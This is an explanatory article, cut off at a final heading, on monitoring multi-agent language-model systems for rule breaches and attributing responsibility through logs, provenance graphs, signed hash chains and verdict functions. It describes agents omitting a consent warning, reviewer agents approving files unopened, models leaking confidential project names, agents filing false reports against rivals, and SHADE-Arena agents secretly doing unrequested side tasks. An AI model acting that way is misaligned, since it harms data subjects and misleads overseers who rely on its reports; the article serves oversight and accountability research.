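# Automated compliance monitoring of multi-agent systems and attribution of responsibility

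## Rules, agents and logs: the background

Automated compliance monitoring of a multi-agent system uses software to check whether AI agents working together follow the rules that apply to them. Attribution of responsibility means identifying which agent, and often which step, a breach can be traced to, and then which person or company has to answer for it. The research field is about two decades old, but it became a practical concern once companies began to hand whole procedures to groups of language models that act on one another's messages, often with no human reviewing what they send.

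An agent is a program that chooses actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model with tools, which it needs because a language model on its own can only produce text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how the model uses these tools. The model writes a function call, such as a database query or a mail command, with the parameters filled in; the surrounding program executes the call and may feed the result back to the model. Every action therefore passes through ordinary software, which can log or refuse it. A multi-agent system is several such agents that exchange messages or act on the same things.

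### How language-model agents divide the work

In the most common design, which Weber calls the orchestrator-worker architecture, a central agent splits a task into parts and hands each part to a specialist agent by writing its prompt. Agents can also share out tasks without a central agent, through a common blackboard, votes or auctions, but centrally controlled designs dominated in 2025, at least among the published case studies of one framework platform. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a reviewer, called the critic, and treats the combination of orchestrator, worker and critic as a de facto standard. The critic is a separate agent because models tend to rate their own output favourably.

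Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a working example from 2025. A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel, and a citation agent matches the claims in the finished text to their sources. On Anthropic's internal test, the system beat a single agent by 90.2%. Multi-agent runs used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as ordinary chats, which made them expensive.

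Two known weaknesses of the design directly affect compliance. Information that one specialist finds and another needs has to pass through the coordinator, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details often disappear or get summarised away after several such handoffs. The guide also warns that a reviewer told to check whether the output is good, but given no criteria for judging it, will rubber-stamp it.

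### An example: the customer list

Both weaknesses appear in the following invented case. A company uses a coordinator, a data agent, a mailer and two reviewers, and the log of one afternoon reads:

1. The coordinator asks the data agent for a customer list for a partner firm.
2. The data agent returns 5,000 records and warns that 400 of them lack consent.
3. The coordinator orders the mailer to send the list and omits the warning.
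4. The coordinator asks two reviewers to approve the sending. One approval suffices.
5. The first reviewer approves without opening the file.
6. The second reviewer approves without opening the file.
7. The mailer sends all 5,000 records without checking consent.

No report of the disclosure follows. The company has three rules that matter here:

- **Consent rule:** no record leaves without the customer's consent.
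- **Review rule:** a reviewer opens the file before approving it.
- **Reporting rule:** a report of any wrongful disclosure goes out within 72 hours.

Researchers in this field call the log a trace, meaning the ordered record of the events and messages in one interaction. They call each rule a norm, which requires, forbids or permits an action under stated conditions. A violation is a trace, or part of one, that breaks a norm, and this trace breaks all three.

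### Why a check on each agent can miss the breach

If the company had put a checker on every agent, and each checker had read only the step in front of it, none would have detected the violation. The data agent gave a correct answer with an accurate warning, the coordinator gave the mailer a routine order, and the mailer had an instruction, a file and two approvals. Only comparing event 2 with event 7 reveals that 400 people's records were sent out without consent. Those two events are the witness for the violation, meaning the part of the trace that suffices to show it.

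In this example, a checker that read all the messages into and out of the coordinator could notice the missing warning, and one that saw the reviewers' tool calls could notice that neither of them opened the file. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a purer case. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each purchase is within the $100 limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. A checker that sees only a single purchase cannot detect this violation, however accurate it is.

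One remedy is to run the check at the end, which Kurady and colleagues consider for an insurance workflow where any account with more than $250,000 of past losses must go to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000, and a later document adds $75,000. They concede that running the check last would catch this, but such a check needs the running total from earlier steps, so it is already a check on the whole trace. They also argue that when several quantities become final at different steps, no single position comes after all of them. This seems too strong, because a check placed just before an irreversible act, like the mailing in event 7, comes after everything that bears on that act, though it still needs the history.

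Sometimes a violation depends on a fact that the agent committing it doesn't have. In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, Wu and Gong (2026) imagine a research department with a secret project called Titan. Its agent logs a bug fix "in Titan module", which is harmless internally. A marketing agent then uses the log to draft an email to customers, without access to the fact that the name is confidential. Wu and Gong argue that no local checker, meaning one with only the marketing agent's information, can reliably catch this. If Titan were not secret, the marketing agent could see exactly the same messages, and the checker would have to return the same verdict. It would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases. Similarly, the mailer would have received the same order whether or not the data agent had found consent for all 5,000 records, so a checker that read only the mailer's messages, without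 looking up consent itself, could not tell the two cases apart.

Wu and Gong ran eight leading models in workflows of this kind, and every model committed violations, at rates from 14% to 98%. These figures are good evidence that the problem occurs, but because Wu and Gong built the workflows themselves, the rates are a poor guide to how often it would occur in an ordinary office.

### Record, detect, classify, attribute

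Getting from the afternoon's events to a responsible party takes four tasks, and each depends on the one before it.

Recording comes first, because no later analysis can recover the breach unless somebody has kept the trace with the warning in event 2 intact. Detecting means comparing the trace with the norms to find violations. Classifying a violation means placing it under a legal category, such as deciding whether the mailing counts as an unlawful disclosure of personal data or only as a lapse in internal procedure. Attributing it means naming the agents responsible, and then the people and companies behind them.

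*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pipeline similar to this one, with monitoring, classification and response stages. It turns every observed event into a case, with fields for the actor, the act, the time, the context, the evidence, an account of what happened and any argument the agent offers in its defence. Unlike the legal classification above, it classifies cases by motive, distinguishing breaches committed in ignorance of the rule from deliberate ones, and justified exceptions from plain disobedience. It also separates finding a breach from deciding whether to punish it, so a breach with a good excuse is still recorded as a breach.

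In their scheme the actor is simply a field in the case file. For event 7 that field would contain "the mailer", which is true and settles very little, because "who is responsible?" runs together four questions:

- Who did it? This asks which agent performed the act that completed the breach, here the mailer.
- Who caused it? This asks whose conduct made a difference to the outcome, which is awkward when two reviewers approve and one approval would have been enough.
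- Who is to blame? This weighs each agent's causal part by what it knew or believed when it acted, and the coordinator had the warning while the mailer did not.
- Who is liable? This asks which person or company has a legal duty to answer for the breach.

### Monitoring, audit and prevention

A monitor detects violations by checking the trace as the agents work, and an audit makes the same check later on stored traces. In *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) contrast both with proving that a system will comply before it ever runs. Such a proof needs a formal specification of the system. Where none is available, as with agents built by unknown developers, the only option is to check their behaviour. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) similarly argues that a building's design document can be verified once, before construction,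 but agents that make decisions every day need continuous checks.

A monitor that connects events 2 and 3 can halt the mailing, whereas an audit comes too late to call the records back. But an audit has the complete trace, which helps with the reporting rule, because nobody can say whether the company has broken that rule until 72 hours have passed. Some monitors are agents themselves, such as the guardrail agents Weber describes, which check the inputs and outputs of other agents and block what breaks a rule. All monitors are limited by what they can observe. Dastani and colleagues call a monitor partial if two different traces can look the same to it. If the company's log does not include file openings, a careful review and an approval given without opening the files produce identical records, so no monitor using that log can check the review rule.

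A company may prefer to make a breach impossible, which the literature calls regimentation. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves the forbidden act possible, detects it and attaches a sanction. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, make the distinction exact by representing a system as a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions, with some states marked as violations. Regimentation removes the branches that lead to marked states, while enforcement keeps them and changes the payoffs at the end of them. In their starting example, the forbidden move earns an agent 1 and the permitted move earns it 0, so any fine larger than 1 makes compliance the better choice for an agent that cares about payoffs.

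Regimentation is probably safer for the consent rule, since a mail gateway could refuse any file that contains a record without a consent flag. But Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, point out that regimentation takes away some of the agents' autonomy, whereas a sanction works like a fine and leaves the choice open. Leaving the choice open matters because rule-makers cannot foresee every case. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency. A car that physically cannot exceed the limit could not make this justified exception.

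Some rules cannot be regimented at all. Grossi and colleagues mention the duty to return library books within two weeks, and the reporting rule is similar. Such rules are broken when nobody acts in time, so there is no forbidden action to block. Software could send the report automatically, but only after something had detected the disclosure. The review rule can be partly regimented. The company can disable approval until the reviewer has opened the file, but this doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads it.

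Grossi and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which the system lets an action go ahead provisionally and undoes it if it breaks a rule, the way a database rolls back a conflicting update. A mailer could work like this if it held messages in an outbox for an hour, but it could not undo the disclosure once the partner firm had received the list.

### From agent societies to language models

Researchers were writing about social rules for software agents in the 1990s, and in the following decade the topic became known as normative multi-agent systems. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defined it as the intersection of normative systems and multi-agent systems. Participants at a first workshop in 2005 agreed that agents in such a system can decide whether to follow the norms. By the second workshop, in 2007, the definition also included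 mechanisms for detecting violations and for enforcing, creating and modifying norms.

The main engineering product of those years was the electronic institution, a layer of software between the agents that defines the roles and the messages each role may send. Designers wrote the rules with a tool called ISLANDER, and another tool, AMELI, applied them at run time. Grossi and colleagues cite AMELI as the typical case of regimentation, because agents in it could execute only permitted actions. *Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes governing present-day AI agents along the same lines, says AMELI also sanctioned violations.

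Language models removed an assumption that work relied on. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares the two generations. The older agents had explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, and they interacted with their environment through formal interfaces. Language-model agents write to each other in ordinary prose and work out how to use a tool from its description, which makes them more adaptable but harder to predict or verify. An electronic institution could check whether a given role had sent a given type of message, but to notice that event 3 omits the warning in event 2, a monitor has to compare the meaning of two pieces of prose. Some researchers in the older tradition object that many of the new systems are not true multi-agent systems, because their models learned to answer users rather than deal with other agents. They may be right about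 the label, but it does not affect whether the 400 records leave the company.

Sanctions have carried over too, but agents can abuse them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes simulations in which language-model agents competed as marketers on social media, as rival chatbot services and as fishing firms on a shared lake. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version any report permanently removed its target. Half of the agents were models with extra training on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to the three settings. In the marketing and chatbot settings, these models filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to, and well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as the others. On the lake their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing an agent that overfishes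 benefits everyone who remains. A mechanism that scored each agent's reliability over time, with growing penalties for repeated false reports, did much better. Its best version wrongly removed half as many good agents while catching the same share of bad ones. One agent's report about another is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the same caution applies to anything the coordinator might say afterwards about event 3.

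## Recording who did and said what

Since one agent's account of another is weak evidence, compliance work relies on records that ordinary software makes while the agents run. Each entry in the resulting trace is an event record. To be useful for attribution it needs at least seven fields: the time, the agent, the action or message, the recipient, the inputs the agent had, the result, and the parent event, meaning the earlier event that prompted this one. Events 2 and 3 of the customer-list case would look like this:

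| Field | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:10 | 14:02:31 |
| Agent | Data agent | Coordinator |
| Action or message | Reply to a request | Order to send a file |
| Recipient | Coordinator | Mailer |
| Inputs | The request in event 1; the customer database | The file and the warning from event 2 |
| Result | File of 5,000 records, with the warning that 400 lack consent | "Send this file to the partner firm", with the file |
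| Parent event | 1 | 2 |

The right-hand column shows that the warning was among the inputs of event 3 but missing from its result. Without the inputs field, the log would show only that the data agent had sent a warning, not whether the coordinator's model received it. The coordinator's software might have dropped the warning by cutting or summarising older messages before calling the model. The fault would then lie in that software, because the model would have written the order without the warning.

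### What agent logs contain today

Many agent developers record events in a format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for tracing what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for a span, the record of one timed operation, such as calling a model, running a tool or invoking an agent. The fields include the agent's identifier, name and version, the model requested, the conversation and the number of tokens used. In April 2026 the conventions still had the status "Development", and recording the text of messages was opt-in. A company that kept the defaults would know when the coordinator ran and how many tokens it used, but its log would not contain the warning.

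Spans also have parents, but a span's parent is the operation that started it. The coordinator's run started both the data agent and the mailer, so their spans would have the same parent, and nothing would connect the order to the warning.

Research systems have similar gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs usually cover each agent's own model and tool calls well. They cover messages between agents less consistently, and few include the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Most logging code runs inside the agent's own framework. Some runs outside it, for example at a gateway between agents and their tools, where it can detect activity that the framework misses but has less information about which agent acted.

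### Concurrent events

Agents that run at the same time on different machines don't produce a single sequence of events, although numbering the events from 1 to 7 suggests one. The machines' clocks drift apart, and in a large system many events share a timestamp. Rutgers University's *Logical clocks* adds that time-of-day stamps can impose an order on events that have no causal relation.

The standard solution dates from 1978, when Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined order without using clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b* if one of these holds:

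- The same process performed both, and *a* came first.
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Because events can be concurrent, "happened before" is a partial order. In the customer-list case, the coordinator's request to the reviewers happened before both approvals. The two approvals are concurrent, whichever has the earlier timestamp, because no message passed between the reviewers.

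The relation captures possible influence. If *a* happened before *b*, *a* could have affected *b*, but if they are concurrent, it could not have. Suppose the mailer had started sending as soon as the first approval arrived, while the second reviewer was still at work. A numbered log might still list the second approval before the mailing. Under Lamport's definition, the second approval could not have contributed to the disclosure, because it and the mailing would be concurrent.

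Lamport also gave a way to compute consistent timestamps. Each process keeps a counter, raises it between events, attaches it to every message, and on receiving a message moves its own counter past the attached number. If *a* happened before *b*, *a* has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that *a* happened before *b*. Suppose the coordinator's request has the number 10, and both reviewers record its receipt as 11. The first reviewer approves at 12, and the second does two other things and approves at 14. The first approval has the lower number, although neither approval could have affected the other.

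Vector clocks remove the ambiguity by stamping each event with one counter per process. If the counters are listed in the order coordinator, first reviewer, second reviewer, the approvals would have the stamps (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 4). Each stamp has a higher counter than the other in one position, so the approvals are concurrent.

None of this helps with messages that bypass the log. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters a second request on another. The system may put the second request first, because it has no record of the call. The same problem arises when agents leave notes for each other in a shared file that the software doesn't record.

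### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records connections as well as sequence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. Its nodes are artefacts, such as a message or a file, and occurrences, such as a model call. Nine types of edge connect them, and the graph deliberately has no edge for one thing merely coming after another. In the customer-list case, the data agent's reply *generates* the warning, and the coordinator's model call *uses* it. A *depend-on* edge would mean that the order would have been different without the warning.

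Some edges are more trustworthy than others, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues label each with its origin. Software can log *use* and *generate* edges directly. *Depend-on* edges must always be inferred, because establishing one takes a test such as a rerun with the warning removed. Edges based on an agent's own statements, such as a citation it attaches to a claim, are the least trustworthy.

If the coordinator would have written the same order without the warning, the graph has a *use* edge and no *depend-on* edge. The graph looks the same whether the cause was carelessness or concealment. Any claim that an agent's conduct was responsible for an outcome is also an inference in this scheme, because a log can show that an agent sent a message but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

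### Reusable ledgers

Companies often need to check old traces against rules written after the agents ran, but full traces are long, so rereading them all for each new rule is expensive. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (October 2026) tested a cheaper method in *Write Once, Check Many*. A writer model reads each trace once, without seeing any rule, and produces a ledger, a short factual account of what happened. Later, a reader model receives the ledger and one rule, but not the original trace, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

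The 900 test traces came from three public benchmarks, 300 from each. In half of those from SHADE-Arena, the agent had secretly completed a side task the user never asked for. The other two benchmarks were τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service, and τ²-bench, where telecom customers also operate tools themselves. Scripts computed the correct verdicts from the tool results. The ledgers that worked best were chronological prose of about 1,100 tokens, and the same small model, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters (12B), wrote and read them.

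Some rules forbade a single action, such as deleting a file. Others combined several facts. A ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, for instance, requires comparing the email with the user's request. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trace that breaks the rule gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one that complies, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the scores for the combined rules on SHADE-Arena:

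| Rule | 12B model, ledger | 12B model, full trace | 31B model, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside email to an address the user did not mention | .668 | .668 | .588 |
| No email to any recipient the user did not mention | .840 | .591 | .630 |
| No unmentioned address in a spreadsheet | .637 | .642 | .649 |
| No more than $100 in total payments | .965 | .924 | .986 |
| Average | .777 | .706 | .713 |

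The 12B model reading the ledger scored .777, compared with .713 for a model more than twice its size reading full traces, but most of the advantage comes from the second rule. The larger model scored higher on SHADE-Arena's single-action rules (.923 to .882) and on τ-bench rules that require counting orders or adding up amounts (.905 to .825). The 12B model did significantly better with the ledger than with full traces on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four.

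A summary can beat the original, probably because the small model loses track of the relevant facts in a long text. Adding the complete action log to the ledger lowered the average in the table from .777 to .691. The 12B model also caught up on full traces when it had to list the relevant actions before deciding, but it then had to read about 30,000 tokens per check instead of 2,100.

Checking a SHADE-Arena trace against eight rules took 240,000 tokens by rereading the trace and 45,000 to 50,000 with a ledger, including the tokens used to write the ledger, a roughly fivefold saving. On the shorter τ-bench traces the saving was about twofold. A single check takes slightly more tokens with a ledger than by rereading, but two or more checks take fewer in total. The saving also depends on the rules arriving one at a time. In a separate test, Nagarajan and colleagues put ten rules into one prompt,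 and rereading then reached similar accuracy to the ledger with a similar number of tokens.

The ledgers failed where the writer had left out what a later rule needed:

- **Long outputs:** on tasks where the agent operates a computer, the ledger reader scored .770 against .896 for rereading, because the evidence lay in file contents and command outputs.
- **Message content:** on two rules about private information and unrequested transactions, the ledger reader trailed by .127.
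- **Who acted:** in τ²-bench the ledgers often recorded a customer's action without saying who took it, which caused most of the false alarms on a rule about roaming.

Even the best ledgers kept an action together with its recipient, amount or file only 71% of the time. The customer-list case depends on what a message contained and who sent it, so it combines two of these weaknesses. A ledger that read "the list was retrieved and sent to the partner" would be true but useless, because it omits who retrieved and sent the list. The benchmark traces also had only one agent and one user, and keeping track of five agents is probably harder. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original traces and having a person read them before any serious decision. That seems right, and ledgers are best used to find the traces worth reading.

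### Tamper-evident logs

Anyone who can edit a log can delete warnings from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no reports of signing or other protection against tampering in the agent-logging systems they reviewed, so anyone relying on these logs has to trust that whoever holds them hasn't altered them.

Computer scientists had worked out a remedy well before language-model agents existed. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose computers, called nodes, belong to parties that may not trust each other. The system relies on two standard tools, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible.

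Each node keeps a log of everything it sends and receives, and computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here H is the hash function, sₖ is the entry's sequence number, tₖ its type and cₖ its content, and ‖ joins texts end to end. Changing an entry changes every later hash.

A node could still rewrite the whole chain, so PeerReview makes nodes commit to their logs with each message. The sender attaches a signed copy of its latest hash, and the recipient logs the message and returns a receipt with its own signed hash. If either node later produces a different history, the other holds a signed hash that proves the change. To catch nodes that keep two separate logs, the recipients pass these signed hashes to a few other nodes that act as auditors, which check that each node's hashes all belong to one chain. The auditors also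 replay each node's log through a correct copy of its program. If the output differs from the log, the mismatch proves a fault, and anyone can verify it.

PeerReview distinguishes exposing a node, which requires proof of misbehavior, from suspecting it, which requires only that it has failed to respond. No correct node is ever exposed, and none remains under suspicion forever. A node that stays silent can only be suspected, because other nodes can't distinguish its silence from a slow network.

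Replay assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Language models usually aren't deterministic, even with a fixed random seed. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed of a model call, but according to its description, reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely. A workable compromise is to log the model's reply as if it were an outside input and replay only the ordinary software around it. The replay then shows whether the software delivered the right text to the model and carried out what the model wrote. It can't show whether the model should have written it, because judging that requires a rule.

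A signature also depends on the identity behind the key. PeerReview ties each key to a unique identifier so that an exposed node can't return under another name. The usual identifiers for AI agents omit information an investigator needs. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* notes that OpenTelemetry's fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act, or under what constraints. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe a design in which a shared gateway links each action to the delegation and permissions behind it.

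What signatures can prove also depends on who holds the keys. If one administrator holds the keys of all five agents in the customer-list case, an outsider can tell from the signatures that the company's system wrote event 3, but not whether the coordinator wrote it or someone else used the coordinator's key.

### Verdict functions

PeerReview looks for any departure from a node's program. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, argue that finding every departure is impossible when parties can communicate out of sight. They look instead for the parties whose departures caused a violation. A set of parties S is a cause if three conditions hold:

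1. A violation occurred, and the parties in S deviated from the protocol.
2. If every other deviating party had behaved honestly, the same violation would still have occurred.
3. No smaller set within S meets the first two conditions.

*Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) illustrates this with a database that a manager can open alone but that two employees can open only by signing together. If the two employees leak data, they are jointly the cause, but if the manager and one employee leak it, only the manager is the cause, because the manager could have opened the database without the employee.

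A verdict function takes a trace and returns all such sets. For a trace *t* that breaks a rule, the correct verdict contains S if there is a related trace *t′* in which exactly the parties in S are dishonest and the rule is still broken, and no related trace does the same with fewer of them. A protocol provides accountability for the rule if its verdict function gives the correct verdict on every possible trace. There are usually infinitely many traces, so nobody can check them one by one. Morio and Künnemann replace that check with five conditions:

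- **Verifiability:** the verdict is empty exactly when nobody broke the rule.
- **Minimality:** no set in the verdict contains a smaller set that is also in the verdict.
- **Sufficiency:** for each set in the verdict, there is a related trace in which nobody outside the set is dishonest and the verdict is that set alone.
- **Uniqueness:** every party in the verdict really was dishonest, so no honest party takes the blame.
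- **Completeness:** the verdict includes every set that meets the other requirements.

They prove that the function provides accountability if and only if all five conditions hold. Their extension to Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, automates much of the checking.

Deciding which traces count as related is the difficult part. Künnemann and colleagues describe a doctor and a chief of medicine who jointly sign an improper request for patient records, although the doctor could have made the request alone by another route. If the comparison includes that other route, the verdict names only the doctor, and the natural objection is that the doctor didn't act alone. Künnemann and colleagues discuss comparing only traces with a similar sequence of steps, or with the same kind of violation, and note that causality researchers have not agreed on an answer.

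The customer-list case has the same difficulty. Suppose the protocol tells the coordinator to pass on warnings, the reviewers to open the file and refuse it if consent is missing, and the mailer to send whatever has an order and one approval. Intuitively, the coordinator and either reviewer formed a sufficient combination. But a dishonest coordinator could have shown honest reviewers a clean file and given the mailer a different one. If that counts as a related trace, the verdict includes only the coordinator and neither reviewer. The company can prevent this substitution by having the data agent sign the file with its consent flags, having each reviewer sign the hash of the file they approve, and having the mailer refuse any file without both the data agent's signature and a reviewer's. The verdict then consists of the two coordinator-reviewer pairs.

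### Proving that the coordinator dropped the warning

To prove the omission to someone who trusts none of the agents, the company would need:

1. Event 2 in full, including the warning, with the data agent's signature.
2. The coordinator's signed receipt for it, from an earlier point in the coordinator's log than the order.
3. The order in event 3, with the coordinator's signature.
4. The coordinator's unbroken log from the receipt to the mailing, to rule out that it sent the warning separately.

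The first three items are easy to collect, because in a system like PeerReview the data agent already holds the receipt and the mailer holds the order. The fourth requires the coordinator's log. If the coordinator refuses to hand it over, the auditors can only suspect the coordinator.

The company also needs a rule that makes a dropped warning provable. If the rule only requires the coordinator to pass on warnings at some point, a dropped warning is just a message not sent, and the coordinator can always claim that it was about to send it. If every order to send a file must repeat all warnings attached to that file, event 3 is a forbidden message, and the coordinator's signature on it proves the violation. Putting warnings in a separate field makes the check mechanical and avoids arguments about whether a vague phrase in the text covered them.

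All this shows that the warning reached the coordinator's software. To show that it reached the model, the log must also contain the exact text of the model call that produced the order, which OpenTelemetry does not record by default.

### Privacy, cost and the limits of reasoning text

A full record of event 2 includes another copy of 5,000 customers' data, so a log meant to prove a privacy breach can make the breach worse. The company can log only the file's hash and keep the file under stricter access controls. PeerReview similarly uses hashes to replace parts of messages that the replay doesn't need. A hash can confirm which file the agents used only while someone still has the file, so this limits who can read the data, but someone must still store it. Ledgers also contain names, addresses and amounts, so using them doesn't avoid the privacy problem. Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping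 log entries for at least months, apart from whatever the law requires.

Tamper-evident logging adds modest overhead to a small system. If PeerReview has to catch every detectable fault, its message traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits it to a few hundred nodes. If a small chance of missing a fault is acceptable, the traffic grows only logarithmically. Neither growth rate matters much for five agents, and having a model read the logs is likely to take more computation than signing them.

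Recording who did what is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel observe in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that administrators of separate domains may be competitors and reluctant to share information. Signed messages and receipts help because each company collects them during normal operation. If an outside contractor ran the mailer, it could produce the signed order and show, without anyone's cooperation, that the order contained no warning. To show that the coordinator had received a warning, the contractor would need the data agent's receipt, which belongs to the company with the most to lose. Contracts can require both sides to open their logs to an agreed auditor, but the companies must agree to this before anything goes wrong.

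Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that the model generates this text, so it is not an observation of the computation behind the action. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored note it never mentions. They would keep the text, label it as the agent's own statement, and test it by replay or have people annotate it. If the coordinator had written that the partner firm already had consent from all customers, the company could rerun it many times, with and without the warning and with and without the supposed consent, and compare how often it writes the same order. Some tools reconstruct reasoning that an agent never wrote down, and Wang, Sun and colleagues consider these reconstructions further removed from the evidence. A reconstruction may help the company decide what to test, but it should not count as a record of what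 the coordinator was doing.

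## What counts as a violation

A trace shows a breach only when compared with a rule, and the rule has to be exact enough for two people with the same trace to reach the same answer. Even the consent rule, which looks exact, leaves open whether consent counts if the customer gives it the day after the mailing. Most of the formal work on norms is about settling such questions in advance.

### The parts of a norm

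An obligation requires something, a prohibition forbids it and a permission allows it. A prohibition can be restated as an obligation not to do the forbidden act. Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021) explain in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* that an act has weak permission if no norm forbids it, whereas strong permission is explicit and usually overrides a prohibition. Monitoring systems commonly treat everything as permitted by default, so a rulebook only has to list permissions that are exceptions to prohibitions.

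Dell'Anna and colleagues write a norm as four parts: the condition that triggers it, its content (marked as an obligation or a prohibition), a deadline and a sanction. Attribution also requires an addressee, the agent that the norm binds. The company's rules have these parts:

| Part | Consent rule | Review rule | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Any agent | Each reviewer | Not stated |
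| Trigger | None, always in force | None, always in force | A wrongful disclosure |
| Content | Do not send a record without consent | Do not approve an unopened file | Send a report |
| Deadline | None | None | 72 hours |

None of them states a sanction. Agents can still break them, because a sanction only determines what follows a violation.

The table treats the review rule as a prohibition rather than an obligation to open files, because a reviewer who approves nothing has no need to open any. The choice can also affect how much work monitoring takes. Roshankish and Fornara, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, discuss a school where pupils must return to class within five minutes of the bell. If the rule is an obligation, a monitor records a fulfilment or a violation for every pupil. If it is a prohibition on being in the courtyard after five minutes, the monitor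 only has to check the pupils who are still there.

### From activation to fulfilment or violation

Each time a norm's trigger occurs, it produces a particular duty, called a norm instance. Fornara and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic rule in Milan: anyone who enters the restricted zone between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. If a car enters at 10:00 on Monday, their system does the following:

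1. It matches the entry to the trigger.
2. It computes the deadline, 10:00 on Tuesday.
3. It creates an instance and records the car's owner as the debtor, the party responsible for fulfilling it.
4. It marks the instance as fulfilled if the payment comes before the deadline, and as violated if the deadline comes first.

If the car enters again that afternoon, the owner has a second duty with its own deadline, and can fulfil one while violating the other.

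The outcomes are reversed for a prohibition, which is violated when an agent performs the act and fulfilled when the period ends. For instance, Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release. Each release creates one prohibition, which any library can break any number of times. The consent rule also has no particular debtor until an agent sends a record. Event 7 breaks it 400 times, once for each record without consent.

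Fornara and colleagues point out that nobody can violate an obligation that has no deadline, because they can always perform the act later. Their system treats the deadline as an event, which matters in practice because an omission leaves no entry in a log. If event 7 happened at 14:10 on Monday, something has to prompt the monitor at 14:10 on Thursday to check for a report.

### Commitments between agents

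Agents can also create duties by sending messages. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, proposed such commitments as a step towards unifying normative concepts. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, content), meaning that the debtor owes the creditor the content if the condition comes true. Suppose the coordinator had answered event 2 with "If I order this file sent, I'll attach your warning to the order." This message would create the commitment:

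C(coordinator, data agent, order to send the file, warning attached to that order)

Event 3 would make the commitment unconditional and also violate it, because the order contains no warning. Attaching the warning would have discharged the commitment. If the offer had a time limit and the coordinator gave no order before then, the commitment would expire. Cupid computes these states with database queries over recorded messages, so it doesn't need information about what any agent intended. Commitments can also be nested, as when a merchant promises a refund if a promised shipment doesn't arrive.

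The person who receives a promise (the creditor) can release the one who made it (the debtor), and language models often get this wrong. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed six models in a simulated workplace chat. The assistant had promised one person to do something later, such as booking a room once an agenda was final, and then someone cancelled the request. Regardless of rank, only the person who received the promise, someone that person named, or someone authorised by the operator's policy could release the assistant.

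Without a policy on who may cancel a promise, the models made two opposite errors. The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, carried out the task in 69% of runs even though the creditor had cancelled it. The larger Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when an unauthorised colleague cancelled it. Some of these failures were forgetting, since the two models also dropped 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. A one-paragraph policy largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person, but the small model still carried out most cancelled tasks. A monitor therefore has to check who cancelled a promise before treating it as released.

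Consent in the customer-list case works like a release. The consent rule protects the customer, so only the customer can waive it. Neither the coordinator's order nor the reviewers' approvals can replace the customer's consent.

### The three rules as formulas

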